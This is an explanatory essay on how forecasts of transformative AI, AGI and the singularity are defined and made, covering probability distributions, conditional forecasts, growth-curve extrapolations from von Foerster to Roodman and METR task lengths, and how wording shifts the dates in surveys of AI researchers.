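# When transformative machine intelligence will arrive: how the forecasts are made and how the route to it changes them

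## What do these forecasts predict, and how are they stated?

A forecast of transformative machine intelligence estimates when machines will become capable enough to change society about as much as farming or industry did. People have made such forecasts since at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good thought that a machine far cleverer than any person would more likely than not exist by the end of the century. AI researchers, professional forecasters and science-fiction writers have offered dates since. Some forecasters extend a growth curve, while others poll experts, estimate how much computation a human-level machine would need, or track the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Recent models also account for AI speeding up the research that improves it.

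Two people who name different years may disagree less than it seems. They may have different events in mind, or one may have assumed that certain delays won't happen while the other includes them.

### The events

The broadest of the events is transformative AI, a term from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) uses it for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That definition leaves a lot to judgement, so the paper adds more specific tests, any one of which is enough. AI would pass if it could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. It would also pass if it could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that went on to transform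 society. A system could qualify without resembling the human mind or having many human abilities. One of the paper's examples is AI that analyses the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Forecasters differ on how much "nearly all" covers and which people the machine must match. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and staff checked, lists eight definitions in current use. OpenAI's charter sets the bar at "most economically valuable work". A stricter version, top-expert-dominating AI, must equal the best human professionals at virtually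 every cognitive task. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, sets a lower bar than many common definitions because it needs criteria that somebody can check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of a standing panel, gives the most exact threshold. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

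Full automation of labour is defined in much the same way as AGI, though it sounds like a later and larger event. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers when it would arrive, and when "high-level machine intelligence" would. High-level machine intelligence is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation when they can do the same for every occupation. Respondents had to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so either event could happen without anyone losing a job. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Yet machines that can do every task would seem able to do every occupation, or very nearly, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. The 69-year gap is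 therefore only weak evidence that full automation would come long after high-level machine intelligence.

There are better reasons to expect real gaps between milestones. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people use it widely and when it measurably changes productivity, employment or the balance of power. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster than electric motors (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so AI may not have the same lag. But a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

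Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, is a higher threshold than AGI. Forecasters disagree about how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence. A forecaster can treat the two dates as nearly the same if they expect the step to take a few months, but not if they expect it to take decades.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

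"Singularity" is the least precise of these terms. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Writers have since used the word for at least three separate ideas, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguished in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007).

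One forecast is of an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", which could design better ones again. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". This causal argument gives the order of events and a reason for them to speed up, but it doesn't give a date.

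Another is a limit on prediction. In a 1983 magazine column, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that the world would soon "pass far beyond our understanding". The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction lists this column as the earliest use of the word in this sense. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge quoted Good's passage with approval and accepted the runaway, but emphasized that people cannot work out what minds greater than their own will do. Vinge also distinguished this idea from von Neumann's, which seemed to concern ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered the creation of something smarter than humans essential.

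The third idea is that technological change in general is accelerating. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that "technological change is exponential", and that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its first years. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) predicts that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence within a few decades, and describes the singularity as change so rapid that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". This forecast starts from a smooth trend in technology as a whole and treats the arrival of superhuman machines as one point on it.

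The three ideas support one another in their mild forms, but Yudkowsky complained that their strong forms conflict. Someone who extends today's trend in computing to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the new minds will not speed up the trend and that their actions will remain predictable. A trend curve can therefore be useful for dating the singularity but a poor guide to what follows. Vinge used hardware trends this way, to predict when superhuman intelligence would arrive but not what it would do. A few authors use "singularity" more literally, for the year in which a fitted curve goes to infinity.

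### Dates as probabilities

Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years, and the date in the headlines is one point picked from that spread. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster divides 100 percentage points among possible arrival dates for AGI.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
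|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 10% | 10% |
| 2032–2036 | 25% | 35% |
| 2037–2041 | 15% | 50% |
| 2042–2046 | 10% | 60% |
| 2047–2051 | 8% | 68% |
| 2052–2056 | 7% | 75% |
| 2057–2061 | 5% | 80% |
| Later, or never | 20% | |

Her median date is the end of 2041, because her probabilities add up to 50% by then. Other percentiles work the same way. Her 10th percentile is the end of 2031 and her 75th is the end of 2056. The mode, or most likely date, falls in 2032–2036, where her probability is densest. She could truthfully say "about 2034" to someone who asked for the most likely year and "2041" to someone who asked for the median.

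The mode comes before the median because the distribution is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive before the present but can arrive very late, so the probability is concentrated in the earlier years, with a long tail in the later ones. The periods up to and including her most likely one hold only 35 of her 100 points, so she reaches 50, the median, in a later period.

Doubt about whether AGI will come at all moves the median later but may not change the mode. If she doubles the last row from 20% to 40% and cuts each of the other rows by a quarter to make room, the most likely period is still 2032–2036, but the median moves from the end of 2041 to early 2051.

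Few people have a whole table like this in mind, so researchers estimate one from a few answers. Grace and colleagues obtained three points from each respondent, each consisting of a year and a probability. They fitted a gamma distribution, a type of curve with a long right-hand tail, to each respondent's points and then averaged the curves. Their 2047 is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute instead reports the median expert's answer, the middle one when all the answers are put in order. The two methods can give different dates for the same group of people.

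### Conditions

Many forecasts are conditional, meaning they hold only if something else is true. The most common condition is that the event happens at all. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

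The 50% applies only within the 80% of cases in which AGI comes before 2100, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, not 50%. By 2065 it is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, seven years later than in the conditional forecast. These figures are rough, because the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

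The other common condition is that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project, which publishes a model of AI progress, adopted this condition explicitly in its August 2026 update. Until then, its supplementary notes had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. Forecasts made under this condition don't include delays from causes such as a law that limits training, so a reader who expects regulation should add time to the forecast.

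Some forecasts make milder assumptions. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" when forecasting high-level machine intelligence, but attached no such assumption to the question about full automation of labour.

### The routes

A date also depends on how people get there. There are five main candidates:

- Scaled-up machine learning means training systems of the present kind with more computation, more data and better algorithms.
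- A new kind of AI would rest on some design or learning method that present systems lack.
- Whole-brain emulation would reproduce a particular brain's internal causal workings in a computer model, at a chosen level of detail.
- Biological enhancement would raise the intelligence of human beings themselves.
- Brain-computer interfaces would join people to machines so closely that the combination thinks better than an unaided person.

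Vinge's 1993 essay named several of these: computers that "wake up" as superhuman minds, large networks that do so together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human intellect. It did not include brain emulation. Vinge suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. If that is right, Vinge's singularity could arrive without AGI, and a forecast based only on AI trends would miss it.

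The route affects what kind of machine intelligence arrives as well as when. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind, in which the mind differs from ours in more than speed. An accurate brain emulation on a fast enough computer would be the weak kind. It could transform an economy, but whether it counts as superintelligence depends on how much speed matters in the definition.

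### The range of current answers

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave a median of mid-2028 for the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The Metaculus community's median for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 that spring, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave 2116 for the full automation of labour.

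## How can a growth curve give an exact year?

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. They weren't forecasting machine intelligence, and they seem to have chosen a Friday the 13th as a joke. But later writers have applied the same method to economic output and to AI, and some of them have taken the resulting dates more seriously.

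### The population curve

Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, because more animals compete for the same food. Von Foerster and colleagues supposed that the opposite holds for people. People communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature, and its growth rate rises with its size. They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve of this kind that came closest to them:

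N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction shrinks toward zero and N grows without limit. The .87 gives the date, because 13 November is 87% of the way through 2026. The fitted year had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so that date was only the middle of an eleven-year range.

The paper also estimates how close earlier people could have come to the 2026 date with the same formula and the population figures of their own day. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The paper gives its own accuracy as about ten years.

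Population growth began to slow within a decade. According to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it passed 2.1% around 1980 and reached 3% by 1994. Yet the actual population in 1994 was still higher than the formula predicted, as Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* The population had already been above the curve in the 1960s, and slower growth took decades to close the gap. Someone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was on track a quarter of a century after growth began to slow. By 2020 the formula gave 27 billion people, more than three times the real number.

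Growth slowed because people had fewer children, which the 1960 paper had suggested as a way to avoid its doomsday. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, for most of history more people produced more ideas, ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people. Once richer families chose to have fewer children, higher output no longer led to more people. The report dates this change to around 1880, but it reached different countries at different times, so the world's growth rate peaked much later. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, calls the slowdown the cancellation of a singularity, and suggests that AI could revive the singularity by turning money into researchers without waiting for people to be born and educated.

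### Why some curves reach infinity

The population formula is one case of a general result. Suppose that a quantity y grows according to

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

where a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, a·y^b. If b is zero, the growth rate stays the same whatever the size of y, and growth is exponential. If b is greater than zero, the growth rate rises as y rises. Integrating from today, when the time is t0 and the quantity is y0, gives

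y^(−b) = y0^(−b) − a·b·(t − t0)

When y goes to infinity, the left side goes to zero. The right side reaches zero when t − t0 equals y0^(−b) / (a·b). Today's growth rate, r0, is a·y0^b, so growth becomes infinite at

t0 + 1/(b·r0)

A quantity can double infinitely many times before a fixed date if each doubling takes half as long as the last. With b = 1 and growth starting at 3% a year, the first doubling takes 16.7 years. The growth rate has also doubled by then, so the next doubling takes 8.3 years, and the one after that takes 4.2. All the doublings together take 33.3 years.

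The table shows how the date depends on b if growth is 3% a year at the start of 2027.

| b | Years until growth is infinite | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | none |
| 0.25 | 133 | 2160 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 2093 |
| 1 | 33 | 2060 |
| 2 | 17 | 2043 |

Two people could agree on today's growth rate and the general shape of the curve and still differ by decades because they had fitted slightly different exponents. The problem is worst when b might be close to zero. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this equation in which progress comes in random jumps. If b is certainly positive but could be arbitrarily small, the curve is sure to reach infinity, but the average waiting time is infinite, so a forecaster can give a median date but not a mean one.

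In the same model, getting closer to the date does not reduce a forecaster's relative uncertainty, even if the forecaster knows all the constants. The error shrinks only in proportion to the expected wait.

### Dates from exponential curves

An exponential curve never becomes infinite, so it can't give a date by itself. The forecaster has to choose a threshold, a level at which something important is supposed to happen, and find when the curve crosses it. The wait is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the time each one takes. Setting the threshold ten times too low brings the date forward by only 3.3 doublings, or a little over four years if each takes 16 months. A small change in the doubling time shifts the date more when the threshold is far away.

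Some early dates came without a calculation like this. Good believed that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by the end of the twentieth century, but gave no curve to support this. In 1993, Vinge looked at hardware trends and expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, without setting a numerical threshold.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match a brain. He started from the retina, the patch of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is simple enough to compare with a program's. A retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large,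 which gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second for the whole brain. Moravec checked this estimate against Deep Blue, the machine that had just beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. By his measure, Deep Blue had a thirtieth of a brain's power, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his own brainpower to chess.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of this estimate. But Moravec argued that nobody would devote a $20 million machine to imitating one person, and set the threshold at the point where enough computing power cost about $1,000. Computer performance was then doubling every year or so, and Moravec expected home computers to have that much power before 2030. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec wrote that robots with computers of the same power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, which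 allows another two decades or more for everything besides the hardware.

Kurzweil's two dates also come from the price of computing. His 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, plots the computations per second that a dollar could buy from 1939 to 2023, adjusted for inflation. On a scale where each step up is a factor of ten, the points lie roughly on a straight line, so growth has been about exponential. The computing power a dollar buys now doubles about every 16 months. A dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005, when his earlier book, *The Singularity Is Near*, came out.

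Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date in 1999, as the year a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that people exchanging text with it couldn't tell it from a human. He treats passing the test as human-level intelligence and has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules stricter than most versions of the test. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he expected computers to be powerful enough to simulate a brain by 2020, but thought that understanding the brain's methods would take longer.

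The 2045 date needs a higher threshold. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction by a group that studies AI forecasts, sets out the argument of the 2005 book:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations a second, or about 10¹⁶ each for ten billion people.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations a second, and the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new machines will then add at least 10²⁶ computations a second, as much as all the brains.
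3. Kurzweil doesn't count this as the singularity, because the change is not yet profound enough.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations a second. Each year's new machines will then be a billion times as powerful as all human brains, and this is the singularity.

AI Impacts could find no reason for choosing a billion. If matching all human brains every year would not transform society, it is unclear why the transformation would come at a billion times that amount. A billion might serve as an upper limit, since something disruptive should have happened by then, but 2045 would then be the latest plausible date rather than the expected one.

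The date given in 2005 also depended on the doubling time becoming much shorter. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ computations a second for $1,000 takes 30 doublings, and each would have to take about six months to fit them between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. At the 16 months that Kurzweil now reports, they would take 40 years, and the threshold would fall in the 2070s.

Kurzweil has since lowered the threshold but kept the date. In 2017 he still spoke of people multiplying their intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045, as Galeon and Reedy (2017) reported in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*. In the 2024 book, he predicts that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold" by the same year. A million-fold increase takes ten fewer doublings than a billion-fold increase, or about 13 fewer years at the current rate.

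Kurzweil still held to both 2029 and 2045 in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). He now describes the singularity as a merger in which people connect their brains to computers and think with both. The 2024 book also notes that "singularity" is used as a metaphor, since exponential growth does not imply that anything becomes infinite.

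### World output and the year 2047

Economists have better reasons to expect a curve that does reach infinity. David Roodman's 2020 model is the most careful attempt to fit one. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world's economy produces in a year, because it seemed a better guide than population to the capacity for invention. His data run from 10,000 BCE, when about four million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each, to 2019, when output was $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars.

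The theory behind the curve is fairly ordinary. In a simple example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation therefore has four times as much to invest, and adds four units of each input instead of one. Each input rises from two units to six, and output rises ninefold to 36. Growth speeds up because technology makes the other inputs more productive, and some of the extra output is invested in better technology. Many textbook models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate however much a society spends on it, which Roodman finds hard to believe over the long run.

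Growth is uneven, so Roodman added random shocks to the equation and ran it 10,000 times to get a range of possible histories. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these runs. Starting from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the 95% confidence range for that median is 16 years either way. The model gives a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite. None of these figures account for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form, which is probably the largest source of doubt.

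Output would have to be growing remarkably fast well before 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post by one of Roodman's colleagues, reports that the model gives a 50% chance that output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

Roodman found that the model fits some periods badly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions from earlier data, so the industrial revolution looks like a real break with the past. Growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than predicted. Points that Roodman gives on the fitted curve, such as output of $500 trillion in 2037, imply that b is about 0.55 and that growth in 2019 should have been about 6.4% a year. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so actual growth averaged less than 4% a year. With the same b and the actual growth rate, the finite-time formula moves the explosion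 from 2047 to the late 2060s.

Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite in any year. The past may be a poor guide, with technology running into limits. Another possibility, which Roodman takes from the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, is that a singularity in a model marks an abrupt change in how the system works, after which the old equation no longer applies. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, output in the model rose steeply and then collapsed. Roodman concluded that the economy is less stable than standard theory suggests and that another explosion is possible, most plausibly through AI.

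An updated version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), still gives 2047. It contrasts this date with the more conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will have less catching up to do. Roodman uses the long historical record to check this expectation, not to replace it.

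### Curves fitted to AI progress

Some recent attempts fit curves to measures of AI instead of population or output. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. In 2025, after METR had tested GPT-5, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* (Valentin2026, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted these lengths to a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. With an exponent of 1, which is close to the one in the population formula, that date was November 2025. An exponent of 2 gave May 2026, and 3 gave 15 November 2026, two days after the doomsday date predicted in 1960. An exponent of 5 gave December 2027. All but the last of these dates have passed without AI becoming able to do tasks of unlimited length.

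The original post reported that this curve fitted better than an exponential, but gjm (2025) showed in *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential* that the comparison was unfair. The code fitted one curve to the task lengths and the other to their logarithms, which made the exponential look worse for the longest tasks. When gjm fitted both to the lengths, the exponential had about half the error of the curve with an exponent of 2. Valentin2026 agreed and corrected the post. But gjm also found that an S-shaped curve, which levels off, and a curve that grows much faster than the exponential both fitted about as well as the exponential, so the existing data were not enough to determine which curve growth would follow.

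A half-joking blog post from February 2026, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted the same type of curve to five measures, including test scores, prices and the share of code that AI writes. Four were closer to straight lines and gave no date. The fifth, a count of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, gave a Tuesday in 2034. The author admits that this count measures researchers' excitement and not what machines can do.

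### Objections and replies

The date depends on which data the forecaster chooses. For the year 1, the 1960 formula gives about 95 million people, while the economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated 231 million, according to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012). Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population history many researchers use, wrote of their early figures that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman started at 10,000 BCE partly because older estimates are even more conjectural. Errors of this size don't undermine the main finding, since output rose about 46,000-fold over Roodman's series and most of the increase came late. But they are large enough to change the exponent, and therefore the date.

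In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil answers the common objection that growth always meets physical limits by arguing that a limit on one technology need not stop the trend. Moore's law, the steady shrinking of components on a chip, followed four earlier ways of making computing cheaper. Moravec gives an example from within the chip industry. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers explained in print why the details could not get much smaller. Progress then sped up, because laboratories already had solutions that most engineers had barely noticed. This is good evidence against trusting any particular prediction that a trend is about to end, but weaker evidence that the trend will last until 2045, since each new technology still has to arrive in time.

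*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers a rule for people who know that a trend must end but not when. Without other information, their median guess should be that it will last as long again as it already has. Kurzweil's 85-year trend in computing prices would then have an even chance of continuing for another 85 years. But someone who applied the rule to population in 1960 would have expected two thousand more years of accelerating growth, and growth peaked eight years later. The rule is useful only when nothing is known about the cause of the trend, and the cause of population growth was about to change.

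The idea of infinite growth also faces a mathematical objection. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that no feedback loop can reach infinity unless the time each round of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero, and Li and colleagues prove for their models that any fixed delay prevents it. New inventions take time to build and adopt. Roodman accepts this but replies that output could still become enormous. Growth in Li and colleagues' delayed model is still faster than exponential, but the curve no longer gives an exact date.

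The most serious objection to Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates is that a fast computer is not necessarily an intelligent one. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", and argues that the software will come from studying the brain. In 2005, the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, and Kurzweil expected working models of the brain to follow soon after. AI Impacts notes that this argument includes no estimate of how much understanding is needed or how many years it would take, so it can't show that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

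Moravec instead replied that a lack of computing power had held the software back. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers moved to cheaper machines and stayed at about a million instructions a second. When their machines began to improve in the 1990s, programs that read text and recognised speech improved too. AI has since advanced a great deal on much larger computers, which supports Moravec's view that AI improves as its hardware does.

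The arrival of human-level AI does not follow the growth of processing power closely enough to fix a year. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, according to the entry *Hans Moravec* in a wiki about Astral Codex Ten. His forecast of processing power was almost exactly right, but human-level AI did not arrive by that date. He estimated the computation needed to run a mind, whereas many later forecasts also estimate the much larger amount needed to train one.

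## What do expert surveys say, and why does the wording matter so much?

Moravec and Kurzweil could estimate when computers would be fast enough for human-level AI, but not when anyone would know how to program it. AI researchers may have a better idea of how much work is left, so several groups have asked them for dates. Their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the largest series of surveys, asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the median date by 69 years, and asking for a probability instead of a year doubles the predicted wait.

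### The surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led this series since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, in which the team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies. A second round in 2022 had 738 respondents. For the third, in October 2023, Grace and colleagues added four publication venues and heard from 2,778 people. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, to keep the survey short. In 2023, 1,714 of them gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (every task) and 774 for the full automation of labour (every occupation).

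| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2022 and 2023 the dates moved 13 and 48 years closer. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the fourteen months between the two surveys. The wording of these questions stayed the same, and researchers from the venues added in 2023 gave answers similar to everyone else's, so opinion probably did change. The dates for specific abilities moved much less. Of 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, respondents expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, and the average date moved one year closer. Respondents expected AI to manage most of these tasks within ten years, so those dates could not have moved as far.

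The earlier rounds show little sign of a steady trend. From 2016 to 2022, the date for tasks moved one year closer, while the date for occupations moved 28 years further away. The date for occupations then moved 48 years closer, so opinion about it is not firm.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025, its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon", and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey. The figures people usually quote are therefore three years old, and expert forecasts once shifted by 13 years in fourteen months.

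### Tasks or occupations

The gap between the two dates was more than 60 years in all three rounds, so it is not due to one unusual sample. The questions differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Before giving a date for full automation, respondents to the occupation question estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a very difficult job may give a later date than someone who has thought about tasks in general. Respondents were told to ignore disruptions to science only in the question about tasks, so some may have allowed for them in the question about occupations.

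Grace and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may imagine employers replacing their workers, despite the instruction to consider only what is feasible. The occupations that respondents expected to be automated last are some evidence against the first explanation. Computing and mathematical jobs were the most common answer, with 91 mentions, followed by science (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). Many respondents seem to have expected work like their own to outlast manual labour, so a wait for better robots can't explain most of the gap.

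Articles that give a date from the survey mostly give only the earlier one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations, and the other 13 gave neither.

Adamczewski proposes treating the two questions as versions of one and pooling the answers with equal weight. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling prevents people from picking the date they prefer, but it assumes that respondents had the same event in mind. If they thought occupations were harder to automate, the 2073 date combines forecasts for two different events.

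### "When?" or "how likely by then?"

Grace's team also asked for dates in two ways. Half of the respondents received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years until each. The other half received numbers of years and gave the probability that machines would reach the milestone by then. A person with a settled forecast should give the same curve either way. Adamczewski's reanalysis includes the median answers before any curve-fitting:

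| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

On the question about tasks, researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the probability within a given number of years gave a median of 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and found the same twofold difference, with waits from 2023 of 17 years (2040) and 34 years (2057). The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same effect, and nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts. The published date of 2047 is a compromise that gives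 the two groups equal weight.

How researchers combine the answers also matters. Averaging the years would be useless because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation is 784,000 years. Grace's team averaged the fitted probability curves instead, which limits any one person's influence, but very late forecasts still hold down the average probability in later years. When Adamczewski repeated the calculation for occupations, the average probability did not reach 80% until 2843.

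An average can also hide how much people disagree. In the pooled results for 2048, a quarter of respondents gave automation a chance of less than 1% and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For occupations in 2080 and 2100, the answers cluster near zero and near certainty, so a group average close to 50% is far from most individual answers. Some of this spread comes from the different wordings, so the researchers would disagree less if they all answered the same question.

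### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly instead of drawing a new sample each time. Its panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about AGI, defined as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so those who later improve by using AI don't make the test harder.

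In most respects this AGI is easier to reach than Grace's high-level machine intelligence. It doesn't need a body, it can fail at a tenth of the tasks, and it can cost more than the people it replaces. Yet the experts' median date for it was 2050, three years later than the date Grace's respondents gave for the harder target in 2023. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

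The experts' median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. They give a 20% chance that it won't, and allowing for this moves the median to about 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The next table repeats the calculation for other chances of arrival, spreading the probability evenly between 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), and from there to 2100.

| Chance of AGI before 2100 | Conditional probability needed | Unconditional median |
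|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2050 |
| 90% | 56% | 2053 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 2057 |
| 70% | 71% | 2063 |
| 60% | 83% | 2077 |
| 50% | 100% | 2100 |

A little doubt about whether AGI will come this century moves the median by only a few years, but the effect grows quickly as the doubt increases. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, so if their forecasts are spread out like the experts', their unconditional median is around 2054.

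This calculation treats the group's medians as one person's forecast. If the people who most doubt that the technology will arrive also expect it late, the median of the group's individual unconditional dates could differ from 2057. Calculating that median would require each person's answers to both questions.

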